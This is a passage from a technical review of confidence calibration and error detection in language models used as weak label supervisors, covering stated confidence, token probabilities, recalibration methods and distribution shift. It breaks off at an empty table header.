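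Their results also suggest that a model can be well calibrated even when its accuracy is low. Across the BIG-bench tasks, they found no noticeable correlation between accuracy and ECE, which means that confidence tended to be lower on tasks where the model did badly. The models were well calibrated even on TruthfulQA, whose questions are built around common misconceptions. However, calibration got worse when the researchers replaced one answer option with "none of the above".

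### Stated confidence in eleven small models

Shen studied the model sizes that matter most for weak supervision and got much worse results, using a different kind of confidence. Eleven models from three families, all trained to follow instructions, each gave an answer letter and a stated confidence. The questions came from TruthfulQA and ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. Shen set aside 200 questions from each set for calibration and tested on the other 617 from TruthfulQA and 1,271 from ARC-Challenge. The whole study covers 25,168 predictions.

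Shen first had to shuffle the answer options in TruthfulQA, because the version used listed the correct option first in every question. Shuffling reduced the score for always choosing the first option from 100 percent to 24.8 percent.

| Model | ARC accuracy | ARC ECE | ARC AUROC | TruthfulQA accuracy | TruthfulQA ECE | TruthfulQA AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 33.7% | 0.497 | 0.522 | 22.4% | 0.631 | 0.477 |
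| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 66.5% | 0.210 | 0.492 | 42.9% | 0.412 | 0.495 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 75.0% | 0.229 | 0.554 | 59.0% | 0.389 | 0.537 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 87.9% | 0.043 | 0.579 | 69.2% | 0.211 | 0.581 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 91.8% | 0.023 | 0.655 | 78.5% | 0.129 | 0.629 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 26.4% | 0.546 | 0.531 | 24.8% | 0.539 | 0.503 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 63.5% | 0.240 | 0.533 | 41.6% | 0.425 | 0.468 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 75.8% | 0.164 | 0.538 | 50.7% | 0.401 | 0.519 |
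| Gemma 3 1B | 25.5% | 0.687 | 0.516 | 23.7% | 0.675 | 0.489 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.6% | 0.224 | 0.544 | 41.2% | 0.541 | 0.527 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 89.2% | 0.068 | 0.509 | 67.1% | 0.262 | 0.640 |

ECE falls sharply with size because accuracy rises towards a level of stated confidence that hardly changes. The median stated confidence is between 0.80 and 1.00 for every model on both tasks. A model of this kind, whatever its size, would become overconfident again on inputs where its accuracy fell. Gemma 3 12B roughly fits this pattern. It is 22 points less accurate on TruthfulQA than on ARC, and its ECE rises from 0.068 on ARC to 0.262 on TruthfulQA.

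The ranking is poor throughout. All the models below 2 billion parameters have an AUROC between 0.47 and 0.54, and the best value in the study is 0.655. With this many questions, an AUROC near 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.02 to 0.03, so many of these values are hard to distinguish from chance. Low accuracy explains part of this. The two 1-billion-parameter models are about as accurate as random guessing, and no score can separate right answers from wrong ones if the right ones are lucky guesses. But Qwen2.5 1.5B gets two thirds of the ARC questions right with an AUROC of 0.492, and Gemma 3 12B gets 89 percent right with an AUROC of 0.509.

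Rewording the prompt did not help. Shen tried a second wording with three of the models on TruthfulQA and got AUROCs between 0.54 and 0.58. One of them, Qwen2.5 14B, had reached 0.629 with the original prompt.

### A lower bound on error after temperature scaling

Some of these models are so overconfident that temperature scaling cannot calibrate them. Shen treats the stated confidence $c$ as the probability that the answer is right, and temperature scaling changes it to

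$$\hat{c} = \sigma\!\left(\frac{1}{T}\log\frac{c}{1-c}\right)$$

If $c$ is above one half, the logarithm is positive. Dividing it by a positive temperature keeps it positive, so $\hat{c}$ also stays above one half. A very high temperature brings every such score close to 0.5 but never below it.

Now suppose that all of a model's scores are above one half and its accuracy is below one half. ECE is an average of absolute gaps, which is never smaller than the absolute value of the average gap. Therefore

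$$\text{ECE} \;\geq\; \Bigl|\sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{N}\bigl(\text{conf}(b)-\text{acc}(b)\bigr)\Bigr| \;=\; \text{mean}(\hat{c}) - \text{acc} \;>\; \tfrac{1}{2} - \text{acc}$$

Shen measured an ECE of 0.283 for Qwen2.5 0.5B on TruthfulQA, where the model was right 22.4 percent of the time. At that accuracy, its ECE must be above 0.276 at any temperature.

In eight of the 22 model-task combinations, the best temperature was 100, the highest that Shen's search allowed. According to the paper's abstract, all eight are within one percentage point of the bound, but the published accuracies show that only five are. Gemma 3 1B is 1.7 points above the bound on ARC and 1.5 points above it on TruthfulQA, and Qwen2.5 1.5B is 3.0 points above it on TruthfulQA. The temperature limit explains the smaller gaps in the other five combinations, because a score of 0.95 is still 0.507 at a temperature of 100.

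The bound applies to a single stated number, not to probabilities for four answer letters. A high temperature makes those probabilities nearly equal, so the largest can fall almost to 0.25.

Platt scaling avoids the bound because its offset can move scores below one half. It reduced the ECE of Gemma 3 1B on ARC from 0.687 to 0.030, while temperature scaling reduced it only to 0.262. The model was then well calibrated, but its AUROC was still 0.516. A filter using the corrected scores would have removed right and wrong labels at nearly the same rate.

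### Certificates and transferred thresholds

Shen also tested whether stated confidence could support a guarantee about the answers that a filter keeps. The aim was to find the lowest threshold at which, with 95 percent certainty, no more than a chosen share of the kept answers would be wrong. Suppose a threshold keeps $n$ of the 200 calibration answers and $k$ of those are wrong. The upper limit on the true error rate is the value $r$ that solves

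$$\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{n}{i} r^{i}(1-r)^{n-i} = \delta$$

At any higher error rate, a result this good would have a probability below $\delta$. For a single threshold, $\delta$ is 0.05, but Shen divides this by the number of candidate thresholds because the procedure tries many and picks one. With 20 candidates, a limit of 10 percent requires at least 57 kept answers with no errors.

No model received a certificate for an error rate of 10 percent. At 20 percent, three of the 22 combinations did, and in two of these the confidence scores contributed little:

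- Qwen2.5 14B on ARC kept 99.8 percent of its answers, and 8.1 percent of those were wrong. Without a filter, 8.2 percent were wrong.
- Qwen2.5 7B on ARC kept 93.3 percent, and the error rate fell from 12.1 to 10.8 percent.
- Qwen2.5 14B on TruthfulQA kept 43.6 percent, and the error rate fell from 21.5 to 14.2 percent.

The first two models were accurate enough to meet the limit with almost no filtering. The filter made a large difference only in the third case, where it discarded more than half of the answers.

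A certificate is valid only for inputs from the same distribution as the calibration questions. Shen took thresholds chosen on ARC for an error rate of at most 20 percent and applied them to TruthfulQA. All five models tested exceeded the limit, by 1.3 to 30.6 percentage points. The thresholds did little to lower the error rate of the kept answers below each model's overall error rate.

| Model | TruthfulQA answers kept | Errors among kept answers | Errors among all answers |
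|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 99.8% | 30.8% | 30.8% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 99.8% | 21.3% | 21.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 95.9% | 49.6% | 49.3% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 14.4% | 50.6% | 58.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 99.4% | 32.6% | 32.9% |

For four of the models, the threshold kept nearly all answers because their stated confidence was just as high on the harder task. Gemma 3 4B's strict threshold kept only a seventh of its answers, but half of those were still wrong.

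Fitting a separate temperature for each task helped Gemma 3 12B, which then kept 34.8 percent of its answers, with an error rate of 20.9 percent among those kept. This method requires gold labels from the new task. Llama 3.1 8B stayed about 30 points over the limit because its scores barely distinguish right answers from wrong ones, however they are scaled.

Shen's design cannot separate the effect of size from that of accuracy, because accuracy rises with size in every family. It measures only stated confidence and does not cover free-form answers. The finding that stated confidence hardly changes with size may also depend on the task. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, asked models to guess a person's age at death and to state the probability that the guess was within a given number of years. They could calculate the true probability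 from life tables. Average stated confidence was 60 percent for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and 72 percent for the 70-billion-parameter version, with ECEs of 0.142 and 0.185. The larger model's guesses were slightly more accurate, but its confidence rose by more.

Similar exceptions occur outside text. *Walking Through Uncertainty* (2026) tested the 3- and 7-billion-parameter versions of a model that answers questions about audio, and reports that the larger one was not uniformly better calibrated.

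### Token probabilities across sizes

Token probabilities rank errors much better than the stated confidence used in Shen's study. *Know When You're Wrong* (Xie, Liu and Yao, 2026) tested five models on seven tasks. It used class probabilities for classification and a version of P(True) for mathematics and trivia.

| Model | Mean accuracy | Mean ECE | Mean AUROC | AUROC on BoolQ | AUROC on AG News |
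|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 | 0.817 | 0.750 |
| Qwen3 30B | 85.4% | 0.116 | 0.810 | 0.778 | 0.710 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.1% | 0.256 | 0.749 | 0.788 | 0.718 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 81.7% | 0.159 | 0.786 | 0.747 | 0.683 |
| GLM-4 9B | 77.3% | 0.111 | 0.792 | 0.826 | 0.809 |

The larger model in each family has a clearly lower ECE, but the gain in ranking is small. From Qwen3 4B to Qwen3 30B, the mean AUROC rises by only 0.004. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, and AG News, which asks for the topic of a news story, the larger model has a lower AUROC in both families. This may be because the larger model correctly answers many of the questions the smaller one was unsure about, which leaves the errors that are hardest to detect, some of which may be mistakes in the gold labels. A larger model could therefore have a lower AUROC and still produce a higher share of correct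 labels at every threshold.

The two Gemma models also appear in Shen's study, where their stated confidence gave AUROCs between 0.51 and 0.64. In the tests by Xie and colleagues, the Gemma models' lowest AUROC on any task was 0.68. The two studies used different tasks, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but the gap agrees with Hobelsberger and colleagues' earlier finding that sequence likelihood ranked one small model's errors far better than its stated confidence did.

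Phalod (2026), in *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, used the same two question sets as Shen. On ARC, Qwen2.5 7B had an AUROC of 0.555 with the length-adjusted likelihood of the chosen option as the score, and 0.886 with P(True). Shen reported 0.579 for the same model's stated confidence.

Part of this large improvement probably comes from how Phalod selected the answers. Phalod scored the text of each option by its average token log-probability and took the highest, rather than having the model name a letter. Under the likelihood score, the error rate averaged over all levels of coverage was 36 percent, which suggests that more than a third of the answers were wrong. In Shen's test, where the same model replied with a letter, only 12 percent were wrong. P(True) may therefore have caught many errors that the model would not have made if it had answered directly.

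The results on TruthfulQA were weaker. P(True) raised the AUROC of Qwen2.5 7B from 0.593 to 0.667, but it lowered that of TinyLlama, which has 1.1 billion parameters, from 0.562 to 0.363. TinyLlama's confidence therefore tended to be higher for wrong answers than for right ones. P(True) also lowered the AUROC of a DeepSeek reasoning model with 8 billion parameters from 0.614 to 0.494, so Phalod concluded that a model's family and training matter as well as its size. For Qwen2.5 1.5B, the AUROC was 0.548 with one wording of the prompt and 0.620 with another.

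After instruction training, token probabilities are often badly overconfident even when they rank answers well. *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness* (2024) reports this combination for multiple-choice questions. *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (2026) reports an extreme case of overconfidence. A Qwen model gave a probability above 0.99 to 69 percent of its answers to English medical questions, but only 66 percent of those were right, so using 0.99 as a threshold for accepting labels would have kept a set in which about a third were wrong.

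There is little evidence on token probabilities for the smallest models. *Does the Ranking Hold?* (2026) found an AUROC of 0.718 for a token-probability score from Llama 3.2 3B on trivia questions, but the model got only 12 of the 200 questions right, so the estimate is very imprecise. A simple measure of word overlap between sampled answers had an AUROC of 0.836.

In *Can Small Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Mudgal (2026) tested four models with 360 million to 1 billion parameters and concluded that their token probabilities were useless for detecting errors. In 32 of 35 comparisons, the models were nearly certain of every token, whether the answer was right or wrong. Disagreement across repeated samples detected errors better, except with Gemma 3 1B, which repeated the same wrong answers. However, each comparison used only 20 to 50 questions, and some measurements are hard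 to reconcile. In one example, a model showed no uncertainty about its tokens but chose D, A, B, D and C in five samples. A model that gave one letter a probability above 0.999 would almost never vary like this. The result is therefore weak evidence that token probabilities fail below a certain size.

### Base models that are calibrated at every size

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues at Apple, 2025) is the clearest challenge to the view that small models are badly calibrated. Nearly all the base models it tested were well calibrated when they answered directly, including those with 1 billion parameters or fewer. Among these models, calibration error was unrelated to accuracy. The paper measured confidence by agreement across 50 samples per question, with the answers grouped by meaning. Its more than 650 experiments covered models with 0.5 billion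 to 72 billion parameters and used two sets of mathematics problems and two sets of factual questions.

Their explanation, like Guo and colleagues', starts from the training loss. Suppose a model gives its most likely answer a probability of 70 percent on a certain kind of question but is right only 60 percent of the time. It could reduce its loss by lowering the probability of every wording of that answer. Nakkiran and colleagues proved that a model is calibrated in this sense exactly when no such adjustment would reduce the loss on the test distribution. They argue that ordinary training finds these adjustments if they are easy to learn, which requires the model to be able to predict the distribution of its answers before it writes the first word. That part of the argument rests on partial proofs and on the experiments.

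This also explains the contrast with the older image networks. Language model developers watch the loss on held-out text and stop training before it rises, whereas developers of image classifiers often continue for as long as accuracy improves, even if the loss gets worse.

The result is more useful for filtering than a low ECE alone, if confidence varies across questions. For example, a calibrated model that gives half its answers a confidence of 0.9 and the other half 0.5 has an AUROC of 0.74. A small base model with little knowledge could therefore still be a usable supervisor, because its sampled answers would differ on the questions it cannot answer.

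The finding has limits that matter for weak labels. Calibration often broke down when models reasoned step by step before answering, because they could not predict their final answer. It also broke down in many models further trained to follow instructions, which were typically overconfident. All eleven of Shen's models had this training. Nakkiran and colleagues also expect their account to fail on TruthfulQA, because the training text contains popular misconceptions that the test counts as wrong.

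Calibration depends on the kind of further training a model receives. Nakkiran and colleagues found that the base version of Mistral 7B and a version fine-tuned on example answers were better calibrated than a version also trained on preferences between pairs of responses. Xie and colleagues found the same pattern in Qwen3 4B. Fine-tuning it on correct answers raised its mean AUROC from 0.806 to 0.879 and cut its ECE from 0.163 to 0.034, while reinforcement learning and preference training made its confidence less reliable. The gain from fine-tuning was larger than the difference between the 4-billion and 30-billion-parameter versions. Weak supervisors often receive this kind of fine-tuning on gold labels, as in the experiments by Burns and colleagues. But Xie and colleagues trained and tested on the same seven tasks, so the improvement may not extend to unfamiliar inputs.

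## Confidence on difficult and atypical inputs within one dataset

Researchers can use an unchanged test set to check whether a model assigns low confidence to the inputs it gets wrong. They sort the inputs by rarity or difficulty and compare the model's confidence with its accuracy in each group.

### Atypical inputs at equal confidence

Yuksekgonul and colleagues define the atypicality of an input $x$ as

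$$a(x) = -\max_y \log P(x \mid y)$$

where $P(x \mid y)$ is the probability density of $x$ among inputs of class $y$. An input is atypical if it would be unusual in every class. Nobody knows this density for photographs or text, so they estimated it from the network's last internal layer, where each input is a list of numbers. They fitted a normal distribution to the training examples of each class, with the same spread for all classes. Apart from a constant, atypicality is then half the squared distance to the nearest class centre, measured in units of that spread. For a language model, they used the negative log-likelihood of the prompt.

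At the same level of confidence, models were less accurate and more overconfident on atypical inputs than on typical ones, so a single confidence threshold lets through more errors on atypical inputs. The tests covered several image classifiers, the language model RoBERTa on MNLI (judging whether one sentence follows from another), and Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter language model.

ECE also grew with atypicality.

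| Network and data | Most typical fifth | Second | Third | Fourth | Most atypical fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, ImageNet | 0.017 | 0.016 | 0.025 | 0.040 | 0.054 |
| ResNet152, ImageNet | 0.029 | 0.039 | 0.050 | 0.062 | 0.084 |
| RoBERTa, MNLI | 0.005 | 0.016 | 0.034 | 0.061 | 0.065 |
| WideResNet28, CIFAR-100 | 0.007 | 0.029 | 0.101 | 0.257 | 0.371 |

The smaller ResNet had a lower ECE than the larger one in every band, so being smaller did not worsen calibration on rare inputs here. The effect varies a lot. An ECE of 0.054 would hardly matter to someone choosing a threshold, but 0.371 would make the scores useless as probabilities.

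A model can have low confidence because an input is ambiguous or because it is rare, and atypicality helps to distinguish the two. An ambiguous input, such as a comic-book drawing of a hog, is typical but fits more than one class, while a rare input resembles little in the training data.

### Recalibration that uses atypicality

Using a single temperature for all inputs can improve calibration on some groups while worsening it on others. Yuksekgonul and colleagues showed this with a network trained on a version of ImageNet in which some classes have far fewer images than others. In the most common fifth of classes, accuracy was 71.6 percent and ECE was 0.019. In the rarest fifth, accuracy was 11.3 percent and ECE was 0.324. Temperature scaling lowered ECE to 0.230 in the rarest fifth but raised it to 0.073 in the most common fifth.

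Their alternative makes the temperature depend on atypicality:

$$\log \hat{p}_{\text{new}}(y \mid x) = \varphi(a(x)) \log \hat{p}(y \mid x) + S_y + \text{constant}$$

Here $\varphi$ is a quadratic function of atypicality, and $S_y$ raises or lowers the score of class $y$. With $K$ classes, the method fits $K+3$ numbers using gold labels from the same dataset. Suppose two inputs in a two-class task both have a confidence of 0.9, and $\varphi$ is 1 for the typical input and 0.5 for the atypical one. If the class adjustments are equal, the typical input stays at 0.9 and the atypical one falls to 0.75, so a filter would now drop the atypical one first.

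On the most atypical fifth of ImageNet pictures, temperature scaling reduced ResNet18's ECE from 0.054 to 0.033, and the atypicality correction reduced it to 0.017. For RoBERTa, ECE was 0.028 with temperature scaling and 0.023 with the atypicality correction. On CIFAR-100, where the problem was worst, the atypicality correction had no advantage. ECE on the most atypical fifth fell from 0.371 to 0.105 with temperature scaling and to 0.109 with the atypicality correction.

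Alpaca's tasks are the closest to a weak supervisor's. The model classified news stories by topic (AG News), film reviews by sentiment (IMDB) and questions by the type of answer they need (TREC).

| Task | Prompts | Accuracy before | ECE before | Accuracy after | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | Most typical quarter | 68.1% | 0.180 | 76.0% | 0.070 |
| AG News | Most atypical quarter | 58.0% | 0.202 | 71.5% | 0.028 |
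| IMDB | Most typical quarter | 88.7% | 0.023 | 92.7% | 0.011 |
| IMDB | Most atypical quarter | 75.6% | 0.063 | 88.3% | 0.021 |
| TREC | Most typical quarter | 74.4% | 0.139 | 89.6% | 0.109 |
| TREC | Most atypical quarter | 54.4% | 0.207 | 69.6% | 0.150 |

Accuracy rises because the class adjustments $S_y$ can change the model's answer. Much of the gain may come from these adjustments rather than from atypicality, since typical prompts also improved a lot. If Alpaca chose "Sports" too often, for example, lowering that class's score would help on every kind of prompt. The atypicality measure also has a weakness here, because long prompts count as atypical even if their content is ordinary.

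The main measures in these experiments were ECE and accuracy. They leave open how much the correction improves the ranking.

### How filtering can widen gaps between groups

In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) dropped low-confidence answers and measured the accuracy of the rest separately for each group of inputs. They used five datasets in which a shortcut gives the right answer for most inputs and the wrong one for a minority. In one, the task is to find fluid around the lung in chest X-rays. Doctors often treat this with a chest tube, so a network can learn to look for the tube and then miss patients who have not yet been treated.

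Filtering out low-confidence answers raised average accuracy on all five datasets, but the worst group benefited less or not at all. On MultiNLI (the same task as MNLI), keeping the more confident half of the answers raised accuracy from 65 to 75 percent in the worst group and from 77 to 95 percent in the next worst. On CelebA, where the network judges hair colour in photographs of celebrities, the worst group's accuracy fell as the confidence threshold rose, because errors were more common among the more confident answers.

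Jones and colleagues explain this with the margin, which is the confidence of an answer with a plus sign if it is right and a minus sign if it is wrong. They measure confidence on a scale that starts at zero for a 50–50 guess in a two-class task:

$$c = \tfrac{1}{2}\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

A filter with threshold $\tau$ drops every answer with a margin between $-\tau$ and $\tau$. The accuracy of the rest is

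$$A(\tau) = \frac{P(m \geq \tau)}{P(m \geq \tau) + P(m \leq -\tau)}$$

so it depends on how quickly the two tails of the margin distribution shrink as $\tau$ grows. Suppose that the margins in each of three groups follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and that the filter requires $c \geq 1$, which corresponds to a probability of 0.88.

| Group's mean margin | Accuracy without filter | Accuracy of kept answers | Share kept |
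|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 96% | 52% |
| 0.25 | 60% | 68% | 33% |
| −0.25 | 40% | 32% | 33% |

Most of the last group's distribution lies below zero, so filtering out the middle leaves mostly confident errors. Filtering helps both of the first two groups but also widens the gap between them from 24 to 27 percentage points.

They proved that for symmetric distributions of this general shape, a stricter threshold never lowers a group's accuracy if it starts at 50 percent or more, and never raises it if it starts below that. Specifically, the logarithm of the cumulative distribution must be concave to the left of the mean, as it is for normal and uniform distributions, among others. The theorem doesn't cover two of the datasets because the worst group's margins have a long tail of confident errors. In both, accuracy started above 50 percent, rose at first and then fell.

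A weak supervisor may well be less than 50 percent accurate on some groups of inputs. A stricter filter could then make the labels kept from those groups less accurate, even as the kept labels become more accurate overall. Jones and colleagues found that filtering helped every group once they trained the networks to minimise the loss on the worst group. That method requires knowing which group each training example belongs to.

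### Definitions of difficulty that build in the result

Sorting by difficulty is less straightforward than sorting by group, because some definitions of difficulty guarantee a particular result. If a researcher calls a question hard when the model has low confidence in its answer, confidence falls with difficulty by definition.

Defining difficulty by the model's own loss makes even a perfectly calibrated model look overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. Suppose a model gives a confidence of 0.8 to each of 1,000 equally difficult questions and answers 800 of them correctly, so it is perfectly calibrated. The 200 wrong answers have the highest loss, so the researcher classes those questions as hard. The model now seems overconfident by 80 percentage points on the hard questions and underconfident by 20 on the easy ones.

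*Alvorada-Bench* (2025), a test made from Brazilian university entrance exams, reports that models' stated uncertainty rises with the difficulty they perceive, and treats this as a sign of self-knowledge. But both ratings come from the same model, so their agreement shows only that the model is consistent. The benchmark's other finding, that accuracy falls as stated uncertainty rises, does not have this problem. A model's sense of difficulty can be a poor guide to its performance. In *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), which used a graduate economics exam, models recognised the hardest tasks, but otherwise their difficulty ratings barely tracked their success rate.

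A better definition of difficulty uses the errors of other models. Bao, Cui and colleagues (*When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?*, 2026) ran eight models with 8 to 70 billion parameters on two sets of competition mathematics problems. For each model, they defined a problem's difficulty as the share of the other seven that got it wrong. Difficulty calculated from all eight models agreed only moderately with ratings based on human data (rank correlations of 0.35 on one set and 0.54 on the other). When they split the models into two groups of four, the groups' difficulty rankings had correlations of 0.52 and 0.85, so difficulty depends partly on which people or models are answering.

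Leaving the tested model out when defining the difficulty bands removes the direct circularity, but models with similar training still make similar mistakes. Direct circularity can also return unnoticed. In a later comparison by Bao and colleagues, the smaller models' average accuracy was exactly 0 percent in the hardest band and 100 percent in the easiest, which suggests that their own answers had helped define the bands.

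### Ranking within the hardest questions

Grimbly (2026), in *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence*, rated the difficulty of 479 English multiple-choice questions by the error rates of up to 5,226 other models. Seven models then answered them, five with 7 to 9 billion parameters and two with 32 billion. The confidence score was the probability of the chosen answer letter. The error-detection AUROC was 0.82 over all the questions but 0.54 on the hardest tenth, where the models gave many of their wrong answers with high confidence. That tenth contains only about 48 questions, so the figure is imprecise, but confidence also separated right from wrong answers poorly on the hardest questions when difficulty was rated by the errors of the other tested models.

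An AUROC for a whole dataset can be high just because confidence is lower on hard questions than on easy ones. The calibrated model in the earlier example gives half its answers a confidence of 0.9 and the other half 0.5, and its AUROC of 0.74 comes entirely from the difference between the halves. If the 0.9 answers are to easy questions and the 0.5 answers are to hard ones, the AUROC within each group is 0.5. Filtering by confidence would then remove errors only by discarding the hard questions, including the half that the model got right.

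Low accuracy and poor ranking also tend to occur together. Across 287 combinations of model and language, Grimbly found that AUROC rose by roughly 0.06 for every 10-percentage-point increase in accuracy.

The same models answered translations of the questions into 16 African languages, which are much rarer than English in training text. Accuracy fell by half, and AUROC fell to 0.60. A filter that kept the error rate as low as it was in English could accept only 7.6 percent of the answers, while a perfect ranking would have allowed 50.8 percent. When Grimbly compared questions that were equally difficult in English, between 54 and 91 percent of the AUROC gap remained. The translated questions were still harder for the models, so this does not prove that rarity weakens confidence directly.

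Stated confidence can still rank correct attempts above incorrect ones when difficulty is equal. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) tested stated confidence with four models on nine benchmarks and found an average AUROC of 0.765 over all attempts and 0.736 over pairs of attempts with identical difficulty scores. The four models include the commercial Gemini 3.5 Flash, so this result may not carry over to small supervisors. The 0.736 figure also averages over all levels of difficulty, while Grimbly's lowest figure is for the hardest questions alone.

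### How far confidence falls as tasks get harder

The age-at-death test by Michael and colleagues avoids circularity because life tables determine how hard each question is. The eleven models' average stated confidence rose with the true probability, but not by enough. When the guess had to be within one year of the true age, average confidence was 34.2 percent and the true probability was 9.6 percent. For the 20-year range, the figures were 80.5 and 92.0 percent.

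The smallest model named in the study, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, adjusted its confidence much less. Michael and colleagues measured the slope of overconfidence against difficulty, which they defined as one minus the best achievable probability of success. A model that made near-optimal guesses and never changed its stated confidence would have a slope of about 1. The slope was 0.94 for this model and 0.87 for the 70-billion-parameter version, but averaged only 0.17 for five models trained to reason before answering. The Llama results are striking because the question states the range, so a model needs no rare knowledge to see that a one-year range is harder than a 20-year range.

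We should expect even a model that is calibrated on average to be somewhat overconfident on hard questions, as in the example of 1,000 labels that all had a confidence of 0.9. Accuracy falls on hard questions by definition, and a confidence score that tracks difficulty imperfectly falls by less. Psychologists find the same pattern in people, but Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, found that the stated confidence of three large models was even less sensitive to difficulty than people's.

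Scores based on agreement between answers track difficulty more closely than average token uncertainty does. Bao and colleagues reworded each problem in seven ways and measured how often the answers disagreed. The rank correlation between disagreement and difficulty was 0.56 on one problem set and 0.53 on the other. The correlation was 0.51 on both sets for the spread of meanings across sampled answers, and 0.26 and 0.24 for average token uncertainty.

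This sensitivity can also lead a filter to discard correct labels, because disagreement rose with difficulty even among problems the model had answered correctly, with an average correlation of 0.49. For example, Qwen3 with 8 billion parameters solved a problem that three quarters of the models got wrong, but it answered only two of the seven reworded versions correctly. A filter based on agreement would probably have dropped its correct original answer.

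Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models*, describe conditions under which confidence works well on hard inputs. They asked the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 questions about simple images, such as which of two patches had more contrast, and made the task harder by reducing the difference between the patches. Confidence, measured as the gap between the logits of the two answers, shrank towards zero as the difference disappeared. In the contrast task, it predicted whether an answer was right with an AUROC of 0.907, compared with 0.864 for the objective difference in contrast. Among images of equal difficulty, answers with a larger gap were still more likely to be right. When the models were allowed to decline to answer, the accuracy of the remaining answers rose to nearly 100 percent.

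These images are hard because the evidence for the two answers is nearly equal, and errors occur when random details slightly favor the wrong one. Wrong answers therefore tend to have small logit gaps. A filter cannot rely on small gaps to catch errors when something in the input, such as a missing chest tube, points strongly to the wrong answer. In more complex visual reasoning tasks, Kumaran and colleagues found that confidence still predicted correctness after accounting for difficulty, but they no longer found the full pattern.

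### Rare questions with familiar wrong answers

Models often make the second kind of error on factual questions. In *Popular but Wrong*, Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025) asked six models, four of them with 7 to 14 billion parameters, who directed a film, who performed a song or where a basketball player was born. They measured each name's popularity by its number of links to Wikipedia editions, and counted how many Wikipedia articles mentioned both the subject of the question and the answer. Neither measure depends on the models' output. They measured confidence as the average probability of the answer's tokens.

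Wrong answers had an average confidence of 0.765. Depending on the dataset, about 40 to 70 percent of ChatGPT's wrong answers named someone or something more popular than the correct answer. For example, a model asked who directed an obscure film may wrongly name a well-known director.

Ni and colleagues then measured how each type of popularity correlated with confidence in wrong answers, holding the other popularity measures constant. For Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, confidence was barely correlated with the popularity of the film in the question (a rank correlation of 0.05). The correlation was 0.19 for the popularity of the answer and 0.27 for the number of articles mentioning both. For songs, the correlation with the number of shared articles was 0.46. The pattern did not hold for basketball players, whose names rarely appear in the same article as the city in the answer.

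In these datasets, rare questions did little to lower the models' confidence in wrong answers, while familiar answers tended to raise it. Larger models had the same weakness. For films, the correlation between confidence in wrong answers and the number of shared articles was 0.20 for Qwen2.5 7B and 0.23 for Qwen2.5 32B.

*Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) reports a more extreme result for multiple-choice questions. Average confidence stayed between 0.54 and 0.59 whether the models chose an obscure name or a famous one, while accuracy fell from 45 percent for the least popular choices to 3 percent for the most popular. The 3 percent figure is far below chance, so the test probably used famous names mainly as wrong options, in which case ordinary questions would show a smaller drop. When the correct answer was "none of the above", the models picked it 11 percent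 of the time and the most famous name 34 percent.

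## Experiments that change the input distribution

Within one test set, rare inputs usually differ from common ones in several ways, so it is hard to tell why a model is miscalibrated on them. Researchers can narrow down the cause by changing the inputs in a known way and comparing how much confidence and accuracy fall. Most of these experiments use photographs, which are easy to alter without changing the right answer.

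### Distorted photographs and repairs fitted on clean ones

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, made an early large comparison of this kind. They trained image classifiers on ordinary photographs and tested them on photographs distorted in 16 ways, including blur, at five strengths. Stronger distortion lowered accuracy and raised ECE for every method of estimating confidence that they tested.

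Temperature scaling fitted on clean photographs kept ECE low on clean and slightly distorted ones, but ECE rose considerably as the distortion grew. To see why, suppose a two-class model has a confidence of 0.95 and an accuracy of 0.90 on clean inputs, so the fitted temperature lowers its confidence to 0.90. On blurred inputs, its accuracy is 0.60 and its uncorrected confidence is 0.85. The same temperature lowers that confidence to 0.78, which narrows the gap between confidence and accuracy only from 0.25 to 0.18.

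Temperature scaling can even make a model's probabilities less accurate. Ovadia and colleagues also tested a model that predicts whether people will click on an advertisement, and they replaced some of its input values with random ones. The mean squared difference between the model's probabilities and the actual outcomes was then larger with temperature scaling than without it.

The most robust method in most of their tests was an ensemble, which averages the probabilities of several networks trained from different random starting points. They used ten networks, but five gave most of the benefit. To check whether the ensemble did better only because it was larger, they doubled the number of filters (pattern detectors) in a single network. Under medium and strong distortion, the larger network was no more accurate or better calibrated than the original.

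Ovadia and colleagues also ran a small text experiment. They trained a recurrent network, an older design that processes text word by word, to sort newsgroup posts into ten topics, and it reached an accuracy of 95.5 percent. They then gave it posts from ten other topics, so none of its answers could be right. Only the ensemble was consistently less confident on these posts than on posts from the original ten topics. Temperature scaling barely increased the network's uncertainty.

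### New subtypes of familiar categories

A weak supervisor is more likely to encounter inputs that look ordinary but belong to a kind missing from its training data than images that are visibly distorted. Su and colleagues tested this case. In their simplest illustration, a network learns the category "vehicle" from aeroplanes and cars, and "animal" from birds and cats, then has to classify ships and deer. The correct label is always one of the network's options.

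Their largest test, ImageNet-25, has 25 broad categories. They trained networks from scratch on 383 subtypes, then tested them on new photographs of those subtypes and on 3,872 subtypes that were not in the training data.

| Network | Accuracy, familiar | Accuracy, new | Confidence, familiar | Confidence, new | ECE, familiar | ECE, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
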